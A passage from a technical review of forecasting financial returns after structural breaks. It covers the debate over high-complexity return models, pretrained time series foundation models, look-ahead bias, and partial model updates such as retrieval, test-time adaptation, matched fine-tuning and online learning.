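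Kelly and his co-authors tested this on monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020, using the random-feature strategy that Coqueret and Laguerre later reran. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15 predictors, so a forecaster can create as many features as they want by drawing new weights. The researchers fitted a linear model with up to 12,000 features on a 12-month window, or up to 1,000 parameters per observation.

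The usual theory predicts very poor forecasts, and they do occur with about 12 features. Only one set of 12 coefficients fits 12 observations exactly, and those coefficients can be extreme. With more features, many sets fit exactly, and the method uses the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as in Coqueret and Laguerre's formula. Adding features increases the number of exact fits, so the smallest sum gets smaller.

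Suppose a model is fitted to a single observation, in which the return is 2 and every feature equals 1. With one feature, the coefficient must be 2. With four features, many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and the one with the smallest sum of squares sets each coefficient to 0.5. The sum of squares falls from 4 to 1. If each feature is independently and equally likely to be 1 or −1 on the next date, the variance of the forecast falls by the same amount. The larger model's forecasts therefore vary less, even without an explicit penalty on large coefficients. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation.

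Adding features can also help a model approximate the unknown true relation more closely. In the theory, this raises the strategy's expected return while the smaller coefficients keep its risk under control, so the Sharpe ratio rises with the number of features. Kelly and his co-authors found the same pattern in the market data, and they report an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the largest models. With its market exposure removed, the strategy's average return had a t-statistic of 2.9, well above the usual threshold of 2. The researchers also found the same rise with complexity in international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates.

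A year after a structural break, a 12-month training window contains only post-break data. If a model with 12,000 parameters can learn how returns relate to their predictors from those 12 monthly observations, forecasters don't need a smaller, less flexible model to use recent data.

### Nagel's critique and the reply

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), Nagel argues that the model learns almost nothing from its 12 observations. When a linear model has more features than observations and fits them exactly, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar today's predictors are to those of each past month. With thousands of these random features, the similarity between two months is approximately

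$$e^{-2D}$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between their predictors.

Most of the 15 predictors move slowly, so the latest months are usually the most similar to today. If $D$ is 0.1 for last month and 0.5 for a month half a year ago, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.37. The forecast therefore gives most weight to recent returns, which amounts to a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, all the distances grow. If the distances double, each $D$ quadruples and the similarities fall to 0.45 and 0.02, so the strategy takes smaller positions. The pattern is the same when the past months' similarity to one another is taken into account, though the exact weights change.

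Nagel imitated this with a simple rule that weights the last 12 monthly returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. He compared the rule with the 12,000-feature model on the real data and on two altered versions. The table shows t-statistics for the average return after removing exposure to the market.

| Data | 12,000 features | Simple rule |
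|---|---|---|
| Real data | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Predictors with randomly flipped shocks | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −1.8 | −4.1 |

On the real data, the simple rule did better than the large model. When Nagel removed the large model's exposure to the rule as well as to the market, its average return fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

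For the second row, Nagel randomly changed the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor. This removes much of the predictors' information about returns but keeps their slow movement and their changes in volatility. The large model did almost as well as before, so it can't have depended much on the information he removed.

In the third row, he added an artificial component to the market's returns that made them tend to reverse. The large model still bet on momentum and lost money. This is the most relevant test for structural breaks, because a model that adapts to a new relation should stop betting on the old one. The component is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 10% a month, which makes learning harder. But noise alone would push the average profit towards zero rather than below it, although the loss is not quite significant at the 5% level.

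Nagel also calculated how much any such model could learn. With 12 observations, a regression can estimate at most 12 combinations of its coefficients, however many features it has. If 12,000 unrelated features all mattered equally, a strategy trained on 12 months would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02 with realistic noise, and only about 0.10 even if the features predicted returns perfectly. A model might still learn a much simpler relation from 12 months, but that would weaken the case for using 12,000 features.

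In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud reply that the recent challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. A set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, *Virtue of Complexity* (Yang, 2025), summarises their answers to Nagel:

- When they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but had no connection to returns, the model lost its forecasting power.
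- If a researcher changes only the returns, the predictors may no longer contain the pattern, so the model's failure to find it proves little.
- Nagel's rule copies a complex model whose behaviour he had already studied.

The first answer is weakened because the artificial predictors lost more than information about returns. Nagel points out that Kelly and Malamud gave them constant volatility, which removes the changes in position size that made the strategy profitable. His own version keeps the changes in volatility, and the strategy remains profitable. This result isn't conclusive either, because those changes may themselves help forecast returns, as he acknowledges.

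The second answer is less convincing on the question of adaptation, because the same problem arises after any concept shift. If the new pattern can't be learned from the inputs, the model should forecast close to zero instead of continuing to follow momentum. The third answer is partly convincing, since people might not have thought of the rule without the large model. But it doesn't show that the large model learned the pattern from each 12-month window.

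Other critics focus on the design of the original test. According to Yang, Buncic found that simple models have higher Sharpe ratios if the researcher adds a constant term and first averages the forecasts from different random draws. Kelly and Malamud respond that the average of many small models is in effect a large model. They also say that a constant term lets the model follow momentum, but this defence is weaker if the model also follows momentum without one.

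### A test on exchange rates

*Virtue or Mirage?* (Kilic, 2025) tests the method on eight currencies against the US dollar. It compares a model that uses 12,000 random features to an ordinary regression on the same economic data and to a random walk, which forecasts no change. The training windows were 12, 60 and 120 months.

With a 12-month window, the large model's squared error was up to 97% lower than the ordinary regression's. So a very large model can be much safer on a short window than a smaller one without regularisation. But the large model significantly beat the random walk for only three of the eight currencies with one set of economic inputs, and only one currency with the other. Its average R² across currencies was negative for every window.

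The large model beat the ordinary regression mainly because regularisation kept its forecasts close to no change. When Kilic did not strengthen the regularisation as the window grew, the large model's advantage shrank and then reversed. He concludes that the results vary with the window because of the strength of the regularisation, not complexity itself.

In the first months after a break, a heavily regularised model and a forecast of zero are both safe choices, but neither captures much of the new relation.

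The two sides now agree more than their dispute suggests. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), Chen, Kelly and Malamud show that a finite sample always limits what a flexible method can learn, and argue that measured R² therefore understates how predictable returns are. That may be true, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has only the finite sample. Nagel accepts that a well-regularised model with many inputs can beat an arbitrarily small one when there are enough data. Capponi and colleagues quote Kelly and Malamud as saying that making such models robust to structural breaks is a question for future research.

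### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The number of parameters measures a model's size only when the forecaster fits them freely. A ridge regression pulls every coefficient towards zero, so each one uses less than a full degree of freedom. Its effective number of parameters is

$$\sum_j \frac{v_j}{v_j + z}$$

where $z$ is the penalty and $v_j$ is the variance of input $j$, if the inputs are uncorrelated. With ten inputs of variance 1 and no penalty, the total is ten. With a penalty of 9, each input counts as 0.1 and the total is one. The model still has ten coefficients, but it responds to the training data about as much as a regression with one.

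Correlation among features also makes a model effectively smaller than its number of features implies. The 12,000 random features all come from the same 15 predictors, so many of them move together. Kelly and Malamud therefore distinguish "nominal" complexity, the number of features per observation, from "effective" complexity. In the theory of Capponi and colleagues, the estimation error of even a model with infinitely many parameters can fall almost as fast as a linear model's when a few combinations of its features account for nearly all their variation.

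The effective number of parameters can be the same for models that forecast very differently. A model that fits 12 observations exactly has 12 effective parameters whether it has 12 features or 12,000. The forecasts differ because the coefficients are extreme with 12 features and tiny with 12,000.

How quickly a model's accuracy improves with more data is a more useful measure than its number of parameters. The forecaster can fit each candidate on the last 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 60 months of data at many past dates, forecast the following month each time, and note the shortest window on which it beats a naive benchmark. A model that beats the benchmark with six months of data can adapt sooner than one that needs five years. The forecaster should run this test separately for dates soon after known breaks, although there will be few of them.

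### Computing and checking

Small models usually take less computation to refit. Denev describes complex models as "computationally expensive and difficult to train for a marginal or no advantage", while the HAR volatility model needs so little computation that it can be refit every day. But when the training window is long, refitting more often recovers little extra accuracy after a break, as the earlier comparison of schedules showed.

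Parameter count doesn't reliably predict computing time. Fitting 12,000 features on 12 observations requires inverting only a 12-by-12 matrix, because the forecast is a weighted sum of 12 returns. Deep neural networks and large random forests don't have this shortcut.

Models that train quickly are also easier to test, because a walk-forward test refits the model many times. The tests by Capponi and colleagues cover 323 months, 17 industries and six training windows, or almost 33,000 fits for each setting of each model. They then repeated the selection with 20 random splits of the data. So many fits are practical for ridge regressions but not for a model that takes a day to train. The Risk.net article *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters* similarly says that repeatedly training a language model up to successive dates would be plausible only if the model were basic.

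People can also inspect a model with three coefficients more quickly than a large one. If a refit in April 2020 changes the sign of the coefficient on the VIX, an analyst can see the change at once and refit without the few extreme days that may have caused it. With 12,000 random features, no single coefficient means anything, so the analyst has to judge the model by its forecasts on various inputs. If this review takes four weeks, almost as long as the market's whole fall in 2020, the newest training data are four weeks old when the refitted model goes into use.

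## Whether large pretrained forecasters remove the need to retrain

A forecaster can avoid most of the work of retraining by using a pretrained time series foundation model. The model forecasts a new series from a window of the series' recent values, which the forecaster updates every day. After a structural break, new data enter this window, so the forecast can change while the model's parameters stay fixed. How far this can replace retraining depends on what the break has changed.

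### How a model with fixed parameters adapts

The HAR volatility model also responds to a crisis through its inputs, but always with the same coefficients. A foundation model is more flexible because it was trained on series with many different patterns. Suppose daily returns used to continue in the same direction and now tend to reverse. A regression with a positive coefficient on yesterday's return still forecasts a continuation. A foundation model's forecast depends on the whole input window, so a run of reversals in that window can change the forecast's direction. Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning.

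Pretrained forecasters adapt most easily to changes in scale. Chronos divides every value in its input window by the window's average absolute value, then multiplies its forecast by the same number. If a stock's typical daily move rises from 1% to 4%, the scaled inputs soon look much as they did before, and the model's predicted range of returns becomes four times as wide.

How soon this happens depends on the length of the input window, because a long input window dilutes new data much as a long training window does. If daily moves jump from 1% to 5%, then after 20 days their average size is 4.8% in a 21-day window but only 1.2% in a 512-day window. The network can still respond to the unusually large values at the end of the long window, but only if it learned to do so in training.

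Pretrained models have more difficulty adapting when the relation between predictors and returns changes. In most finance tests, they receive only the past values of the series they forecast. If oil prices stop predicting stock returns, past stock returns alone don't directly show the change. Some newer models, such as Chronos-2, accept other series as inputs, but they still have to infer the new relation from the few observations since the break.

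Even when the input contains the new relation, one series may be too short to reveal it. The correlation between one day's return and the next, estimated from 512 days, has a standard error of about 0.044, so a true correlation of −0.05 is hard to tell from zero. With only 20 days since a break, the standard error is about 0.22. A forecaster who retrains on thousands of stocks can detect a much weaker pattern, provided the stocks share it.

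In-context learning works when the pattern is strong enough. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested five foundation models on artificial series that kept the sizes of real one-minute returns but gave each return an 80% chance of having the same sign as the one before. The models received the last 400 minutes and forecast the next five. In 19 of 20 combinations of model, input format and market, the average error was 2% to 5% lower than that of a forecast of no change. A forecaster who knew the rule would have reduced the error by 7% to 9%, and a ridge regression fitted to series of this kind reduced it by about 6%.

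The foundation models picked up part of a new relation without retraining, though generally less than a simple model trained on it. Upadhyay tested two of the models repeatedly, and at 30 minutes, where the pattern matters less, their errors were 7% to 12% higher than those of a no-change forecast. Patterns in real returns are also far weaker than an 80% chance of repetition.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) prove in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* that networks of this type can in principle detect a regime change in their input and adapt to it. The size of the network in their construction depends on how much information it receives about the date of the change. They also improved a pretrained model's volatility forecasts around US interest rate announcements by giving it the announcement dates. Forecasters know these dates in advance, but not the dates of most structural breaks.

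### Public models against models trained on financial data

Rahimikia and colleagues tested foundation models on daily stock returns from 94 countries and regions, covering 1990 to 2023. Their main test forecasts the next day's excess return for about 10,000 US stocks from 2001 to 2023. They used the models in three ways:

- As supplied: the public model, with the same parameters in all 23 test years.
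- Fine-tuned: the public model, trained further for each test year on US returns from 1990 to the end of the previous year.
- From scratch: a new and smaller model for each test year, trained only on those US returns.

CatBoost, the boosted-tree benchmark, was refitted on the same yearly expanding window. The table shows the results for Chronos with 21 and 512 days of input. The Sharpe ratios are calculated before trading costs, for a portfolio that each day buys the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorts the 10% with the lowest.

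| Model | R², 21 days | R², 512 days | Sharpe ratio, 21 days | Sharpe ratio, 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.04% | −0.03% | 6.72 | 6.39 |
| Chronos as supplied | −23.84% | −1.37% | −2.52 | 2.92 |
| Chronos fine-tuned | −2.30% | −1.89% | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| Chronos from scratch | −1.43% | −0.59% | 2.56 | 5.42 |

With short inputs, off-the-shelf Chronos ranked stocks the wrong way round. Rahimikia and colleagues attribute this to the model extrapolating recent returns, whereas daily stock returns tend to reverse. Longer inputs improved its ranking, but training on stock returns helped more. With 21 days of input, the version trained from scratch had a clearly positive Sharpe ratio. In this case, the model had to learn a relation specific to stock returns during training, because the recent inputs did not supply it.

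The high Sharpe ratios come mostly from small companies, which are expensive to trade. With 512 days of input, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of stocks and 0.16 among the largest quarter. Chronos trained from scratch had ratios of 10.99 and 0.82, so it did better than CatBoost among large companies.

Larger public models weren't consistently more accurate. Without further training and with 512 days of input, the 20-million-parameter version of Chronos had an R² of −0.75%, while the 710-million-parameter version had an R² of −1.37%.

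More training data helped some models a great deal. TimesFM, trained from scratch on US returns with 20 million parameters, had a Sharpe ratio of 3.61 with 512 days of input. Adding stock returns from other countries lowered it slightly, to 3.30. Also adding over a billion monthly values of company characteristics raised it to 7.62, above CatBoost's 6.39, although the R² was still about −1.3%. Replacing the company data with the same amount of artificial series gave a Sharpe ratio of 7.07. Artificial series contain no news about markets, so most of this gain must have come from the amount and variety of the training data rather than from more recent information.

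Trading costs removed nearly all of these profits. With a cost of 0.2% a day, the best Sharpe ratio among the main models was 0.06. With costs of about 0.11% for large companies and 0.21% for small ones, the best was 0.71, against 0.16 for CatBoost. These figures probably overstate the effect of trading costs, because Rahimikia and colleagues charged the cost every day on every position, including those kept from the day before.

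Yearly results show no general collapse during crises. Many of the models with long inputs made money before costs in both the early-2000s recession and the 2008 financial crisis. All the models weakened towards the end of the test, including CatBoost and the foundation models that the researchers retrained every year. This suggests that returns became less predictable, which retraining can't reverse. A yearly Sharpe ratio combines a crash with the recovery, so it can't show how well a model forecast in the first weeks after a break.

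Comparing the three versions of Chronos doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. The public model has never been updated and another version is trained from scratch every year, but the two also differ in training data and in size. The public model has 710 million parameters and the one trained from scratch has 46 million. When both had 46 million parameters and 512 days of input, the public model had an R² of −1.27% and the one trained from scratch −0.59%. This improvement could still come from training on financial data at all rather than from updating that data every year.

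Yearly updates don't guarantee an improvement. With 512 days of input, the fine-tuned version did worse than the unchanged public model on both measures. Rahimikia and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings for fine-tuning, so other settings might have worked better. To measure the value of yearly retraining, they would have needed a control model trained only on financial data up to 2000 and never updated.

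### Yearly versions against a frozen one

That control is possible because Rahimikia and colleagues published their yearly models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, used them to forecast excess returns in the US and 13 other stock markets over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. They tested three versions of Chronos and two of TimesFM. For each forecast, they could choose which year's parameters to use while keeping the input the same.

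The models updated yearly had predictive value. For the US market, the smallest Chronos model had an R² of 3.5% at one month and 15.1% at six months, relative to a historical-average forecast. The six-month figure is less certain than it looks, because the test covers a little over two decades and so contains fewer than 50 non-overlapping six-month periods.

Chen and colleagues then compared the models updated each year with frozen versions trained only on data up to 2000. The two were identical for forecasts starting in 2001, and the frozen versions were out of date from 2002 onwards. On US returns, the frozen versions had a higher squared error. Across the five models and four horizons, the median difference was 15.1% of the squared error from using the historical average as the forecast. That is as large as the small Chronos model's whole advantage at six months.

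This is strong evidence against training a financial foundation model once on a short history and never updating it, but it doesn't show that a change in the market caused the frozen model's worse results. The frozen model, the version from 2000, had only 11 years of training data, mostly from a period of rising US share prices, while the later versions had up to three times as many years. The comparison is also between one training run and more than 20, so an unlucky run in 2000 would affect the frozen model throughout the test but the updated model for only one year.

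The version trained up to 2009 degraded much less than the version from 2000. On forecasts for periods after its training data ended, its error exceeded the updated model's by a median of only 1.5% of the error of the historical-average forecast. Its training data covered nearly twice as many years and included the financial crisis, so the amount and variety of training data may have mattered more than their age.

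The gain from a single yearly update was smaller still. Compared with parameters one year older, parameters trained up to the end of the previous year reduced the error by an average of 0.7% of the historical-average forecast's error in the US, and by 0.85% in the other 13 markets. For a model with a long training history, a forecaster would therefore lose little by retraining every two years instead of every year. One new version of Chronos took Rahimikia and colleagues roughly 25 to 50 hours to train, so the time saved could be worthwhile.

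Even this small gain is uncertain, because versions from neighbouring years can give very different forecasts. For the larger TimesFM model, switching to the version trained on one more year of data changed the sign of the one-month forecast in 28% of months. These models were trained on the daily returns of individual companies, but Chen and colleagues applied them to the monthly returns of whole markets, so the results may differ for the daily stock forecasts they were built to make.

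### Tests on single stocks and index futures

Other researchers have asked whether public models can forecast a single asset without financial training. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) compared six pretrained models with five neural networks trained from scratch on each stock's history. All the models used 512 past observations to forecast the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan Chase and Meta over the next 20 trading days.

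Pretrained models had the smallest error in eight of the ten tasks (five stocks, each with returns calculated in two ways). A network trained from scratch had the smallest error in both tasks for Meta. But the improvements over a forecast of zero return were only around a tenth of a percent, and they were statistically significant only for Chronos on Amazon and for Moirai-2.0, a Salesforce model, on Alphabet. The pretrained models may have beaten the other networks because one stock's history is too short to train a neural network well. They are convenient when data are scarce, but these results don't show that they adapt to changes in the market.

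Upadhyay's test on real data used futures on the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500. The main test data run from January 2025 to the spring of 2026. He fixed his analysis plan before opening them but did not register it with an outside body. The five models forecast returns over the next 5 to 120 minutes from four kinds of input.

None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market beat a forecast of no change. The best combination's average error was 0.7% higher than that of the no-change forecast. The models also forecast moves of about the same size when Upadhyay randomized the signs of past returns, so they were responding to noise. The test could not have detected very weak signals, and it doesn't rule out profitable ones.

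A separate experiment with Kronos, a foundation model pretrained on financial price records, produced the same ranking as the tests of Chronos with long inputs. As supplied, Kronos had an error on Nasdaq futures 72% higher than that of a no-change forecast, which needs no training. Fine-tuning raised the gap to 99%. A version that Upadhyay trained from scratch on Nasdaq futures from 2018 to 2022 did better, but its error was still 10% higher than that of the no-change forecast.

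Volatility should suit these models better, since recent inputs contain so much information about it. In the main test, Moirai-2.0 beat HAR on QLIKE at five minutes, by 2.9% on the Nasdaq and 1.9% on the S&P 500. But Upadhyay had rescaled its input using a weighted average of recent squared returns, and that average alone beat HAR by 4.5% and 3.2%. The adaptation to changing volatility came from this simple average, which any forecaster can update without a foundation model.

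### Look-ahead in pretrained models

A test of a pretrained model has two cut-off dates, the last date in the input window and the last date in the training data. Suppose a researcher asks a model to forecast March 2020 from returns up to the end of February. If its training data runs to 2023, its parameters already reflect the crash and the rapid recovery, so the test may make the crisis look easier to forecast than it was.

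Leaving the target series out of the training data doesn't fully prevent leakage from the test period. A model that wasn't trained on US stock returns may still have been trained on German ones, which fell in the same weeks. Rahimikia and colleagues warn that the public models' training data may overlap with the period used to test them. If this overlap helped the models, they would have done even worse in real time, which would strengthen the case against using them unchanged.

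Look-ahead doesn't always improve the results. Chen and colleagues repeated their forecasts with versions of the models trained on data up to the year of the forecast, and up to one and two years after it. When trained only on US returns, these versions were less accurate in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median loss of accuracy was 5.9% of the historical average's error. When trained on global data, the later versions were more accurate by a median of 1.4%. A researcher therefore can't correct a contaminated test by subtracting a standard amount.

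Language models show a clearer benefit from later data. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents 12 models with training data ending in successive years from 2013 to 2024 and tests them on 61,000 sets of company news headlines. When a model's training data covered the outcomes, its signal had a return premium of 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation. A headline names a company and an event, so a language model may connect it with what happened next, whereas a window of returns is probably much harder to match to a particular date.

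Researchers can check for look-ahead by comparing a model's errors before and after the end of its training data. Upadhyay found almost no difference. In one example, the error of Chronos was 1.086 times that of a no-change forecast before the cut-off and 1.084 times after it. He also tested the models on 39 days in September and October 2026, after all of them had been released, and again none beat the no-change forecast.

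The public versions of Chronos and TimesFM cannot be cleanly tested on a crisis like that of March 2020, because they came out years later and their training data may include it. A version trained only on data up to 2019 avoids this problem, although its network design still dates from after the crash. A clean test of the public models requires a crisis that begins after their release.

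## Updating a model without retraining it from scratch

A full refit estimates every parameter again, which can take days for a large network. Soon after a structural break, there may also be too few new observations to estimate so many parameters. A partial update changes the model less. The forecaster can keep the parameters fixed and supply examples from similar past periods, adjust a few settings inside a network, fine-tune the network on selected data, or move every parameter slightly after each new observation.

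### Looking up similar past periods

Retrieval can update a model's forecasts without changing its parameters. The forecaster stores past episodes, and the model uses some of them as extra inputs, giving most weight to those that resemble the present. An episode that ended last week can therefore affect today's forecast.

Wood, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Learning Patterns in Financial Time-Series for Trend-Following Strategies*, used this idea in X-Trend, a network that trades 50 futures contracts. In its main version, it works as follows:

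1. Cut the price histories of all the contracts into segments wherever a statistical procedure finds a change.
2. Draw 10 to 30 segments at random from earlier dates.
3. Compare the contract's recent prices with each segment $i$ to get a similarity score $s_i$.
4. Average the information in the segments, including the returns that followed each day, with the weights below.
5. Choose a position from this average and the contract's recent prices.

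$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

From 2018 to 2023, the best version of X-Trend had a Sharpe ratio of 2.70 before trading costs, 18.9% higher than the 2.27 of a similar network without retrieval. In the pandemic, both networks began losing money on 29 January 2020. X-Trend's largest loss was 26%, and it recovered in 162 trading days, compared with 34% and 254 days for the other network. Retrieval may have made the losses smaller and shorter.

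The 18.9% gain was the best result of 27 versions. The average gain was about 6%, and five versions did slightly worse than the network without retrieval. Changing the training objective without adding retrieval raised the Sharpe ratio by 7.2%. The nine retrieval versions with that objective gained 5.6% on average, so retrieval added nothing there, although it did help with the other two objectives. Wood and colleagues refitted all the networks every five years, so their test doesn't show whether retrieval can replace more frequent refits.

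Retrieval fails when nothing similar has happened before, because the weights always add up to 1. Two segments with similarity scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27%, and so do two very poor matches with scores of −8 and −9. Later layers of the network can learn to discount poor matches, but they haven't been trained on anything like an unprecedented event. X-Trend can also miss a good match, because it compares the present with only a small random sample of the past.

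Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, searched 2007–2023 for the five days most similar to the present. They measured similarity by news headlines and four economic series: inflation, unemployment, output growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. A simple classifier then used the headlines from those five days, along with current price data, to forecast whether a share price would rise overnight. They fitted the classifier on the S&P 500 and tested it, without refitting, on Apple and ExxonMobil in 2024.

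For Apple, the strategy with retrieval had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with −0.01 using the same kinds of data without retrieval. But its forecasts were right only 45% of the time, and a Sharpe ratio estimated from one year has a standard error of about 1, so the profit could easily be luck. For ExxonMobil, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.61 with retrieval and 2.65 without it. The higher figure is doubtful because Khanna and colleagues also report that the strategy without retrieval had losses that exceeded its gains.

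Their examples show that a search for the nearest past days returns matches even when none are good. For Apple, it matched dates in January, February and September 2024 to the same two days, 19 July 2018 and 31 January 2020, although the researchers' plots place the 2024 data far from the training data. The S&P 500 began to crash three weeks after 31 January 2020, but nothing comparable happened in early 2024. A forecaster can reduce the risk of relying on a poor match by setting a minimum similarity and forecasting close to zero when no past period reaches it.

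### Adjusting only the normalisation settings

Many neural networks rescale the signals that pass between their layers. For a signal $u$, the network calculates

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are parameters learned in training. Test-time adaptation changes only these settings. It uses recent inputs without their outcomes, so it can begin on the first days of a crisis.

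The simplest version recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from recent inputs. This corrects for a change in scale inside the network, much as Chronos corrects for one in its input window.

A stronger version also changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$, in small steps that reduce a penalty that can be calculated before the outcomes are known. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) penalised forecasts of market direction for being uncertain and for changing when the inputs changed slightly. Penalising uncertainty is risky when direction is almost impossible to forecast. If the true probability of a rise is 50%, a forecast of 50% has an expected log loss of 0.693, and a forecast of 70% has an expected log loss of 0.780.

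The researchers trained a small network on data from 2000 to 2016, chose its settings using 2017 to 2019, and tested it on 2020 to 2025. The table shows how often it correctly predicted the next day's direction for SPY and QQQ, funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, and for the euro–dollar exchange rate.

| Update | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
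| New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

With about 1,500 test days, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so only the 46.3% is clearly different from a coin toss. Wu and colleagues also compared forecast losses, which take the predicted probabilities into account. On SPY and QQQ, recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gave significantly lower losses than no update, while the stronger version gave significantly higher losses, despite its penalty on large daily changes. The paper also reports a significant improvement on EUR/USD, but the sign of its test statistic indicates the opposite.

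Recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is therefore the safer default, although its benefit is small. It suits a covariate shift that changes the level or scale of the inputs but, like input monitoring, does not help with a concept shift that leaves the inputs looking the same. When Wu and colleagues artificially changed the seasonal pattern in electricity transformer data, the network had an R² of −20.8 even with recalculated $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

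### Fine-tuning on matched data

Fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. The result depends on the data, and more data can make it worse. *Volatility-Clustering Adaptation for Financial Time Series* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning on a small part of the historical data with the right volatility works better than using all of it.

Researchers fine-tuned Kronos, a model pretrained on financial price records, on Chinese stocks in the CSI 300 and CSI 500 indices and on 20 cryptocurrencies. The stock data covered 2015 to 2017 for training and 2019 to 2020 for testing. They added a penalty to the usual training objective so that the model's simulated prices would reproduce volatility clustering, the tendency of large moves to follow large moves.

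The researchers compared the oldest 10% of the training data with the newest 10%. The matched slice was the one whose volatility was closer to the test period's. For the CSI 300 stocks, the standard deviation of daily returns was 2.98% in the oldest slice, 1.92% in the newest and 2.53% in the test period, so the oldest slice was matched. Using a validation period before the test gave the same matches, so a forecaster could have chosen the slices in advance.

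The next table shows the change in accuracy on 32-period forecasts relative to Kronos without fine-tuning. The score averages the percentage improvements in ranking prices along the forecast path and in forecasting volatility.

| Data | Matched slice | Matched 10% | Other 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | Oldest | +3.4% | −15.1% | +1.6% |
| CSI 500 | Oldest | +5.0% | +1.5% | +1.3% |
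| Cryptocurrencies | Newest | +4.4% | −13.8% | −5.5% |

For both groups of stocks, data from early 2015 were more useful than data from late 2017. This can happen because, in the earlier formula for mixing old and new data, the bias from an old observation depends on how much the relation differed at the time, not on the observation's age. Age is only a rough guide to that difference, and it is misleading when the market returns to conditions like those of an earlier period.

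The matched slice's advantage over all the data is less certain than its advantage over the other slice. On the CSI 300, repeated training runs on the matched slice had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, about twice the gap between the matched slice and all the data. At 16 periods the advantage disappeared, and fine-tuning on a small slice made Kronos worse whichever slice the researchers used. HAR and another classical volatility model beat every fine-tuned version of Kronos on QLIKE, the volatility loss used in earlier comparisons.

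Nguyen and colleagues did not compare matched data with data from the weeks just before the test, because even their newest stock data were at least a year old when the test began. After a break unlike any earlier one, only data from the most recent weeks contain the new relationship. Volatility is also an incomplete measure of similarity. Both 2008 and early 2020 were volatile, but prices fell much faster in 2020.

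### Learning from each new outcome

Online learning updates a model after every outcome instead of waiting for a refit. For a forecast of an average, the update is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - m_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is the new estimate, $y_t$ is the latest outcome and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This is equivalent to down-weighting old data with $\gamma = 1 - \alpha$. A neural network makes a similar small correction to each of its parameters.

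With a high learning rate $\alpha$, the estimate adapts quickly but also follows noise. If the average shifts by $\delta$, the bias after $n$ observations is $(1-\alpha)^n\delta$, and noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds a variance of $\alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimate for $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$.

| Learning rate | No shift | 20 observations after | 100 after | 500 after |
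|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.207 | 0.094 | 0.004 |

Each of the three learning rates performs best at some point after the shift. A forecaster who chooses one from past results therefore gets the rate that suited how often breaks occurred in the past.

Wong and Barahona (2023), in *Deep Incremental Learning for Financial Temporal Tabular Datasets with Distribution Shifts*, encountered this problem with weekly data from Numerai, a hedge fund that holds a public competition to rank stocks. One of their models used the update above to track how well each of about 2,100 stock characteristics had predicted returns. The best learning rate was 0.02 from May 2018 to December 2019 (equivalent to averaging over about two years), but 0.005 from April 2020 to June 2023 (nearly eight years).

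At the end of the test period, Numerai's fund lost money for four months in a row from March 2023, with a total loss of more than 33%. Models with low learning rates, which had done worst before, did better in those months than models with high ones. Faster adaptation can make losses worse when a recent pattern reverses, and the faster models had probably put more weight on characteristics that had recently worked and then stopped working.

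Wong and Barahona's main design has two layers that update at different speeds. In the version that did best, the first layer contains boosted-tree models that each leave out one of ten groups of characteristics and are refit from scratch every 50 weeks. The second layer combines their forecasts, either as a simple average or with weights re-estimated every week. Estimating a few weights takes far less data than fitting a full set of trees, so the second layer should be able to adapt sooner.

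The weekly weights did not significantly improve on the simple average. Little could be learned during the setback, possibly because outcomes arrive late. The weights come from 26 weeks of past forecasts whose outcomes are known, so the newest of these forecasts are already several weeks old. For a forecast of the tenth week of the setback, only 3 of the 26 weeks came from the setback.

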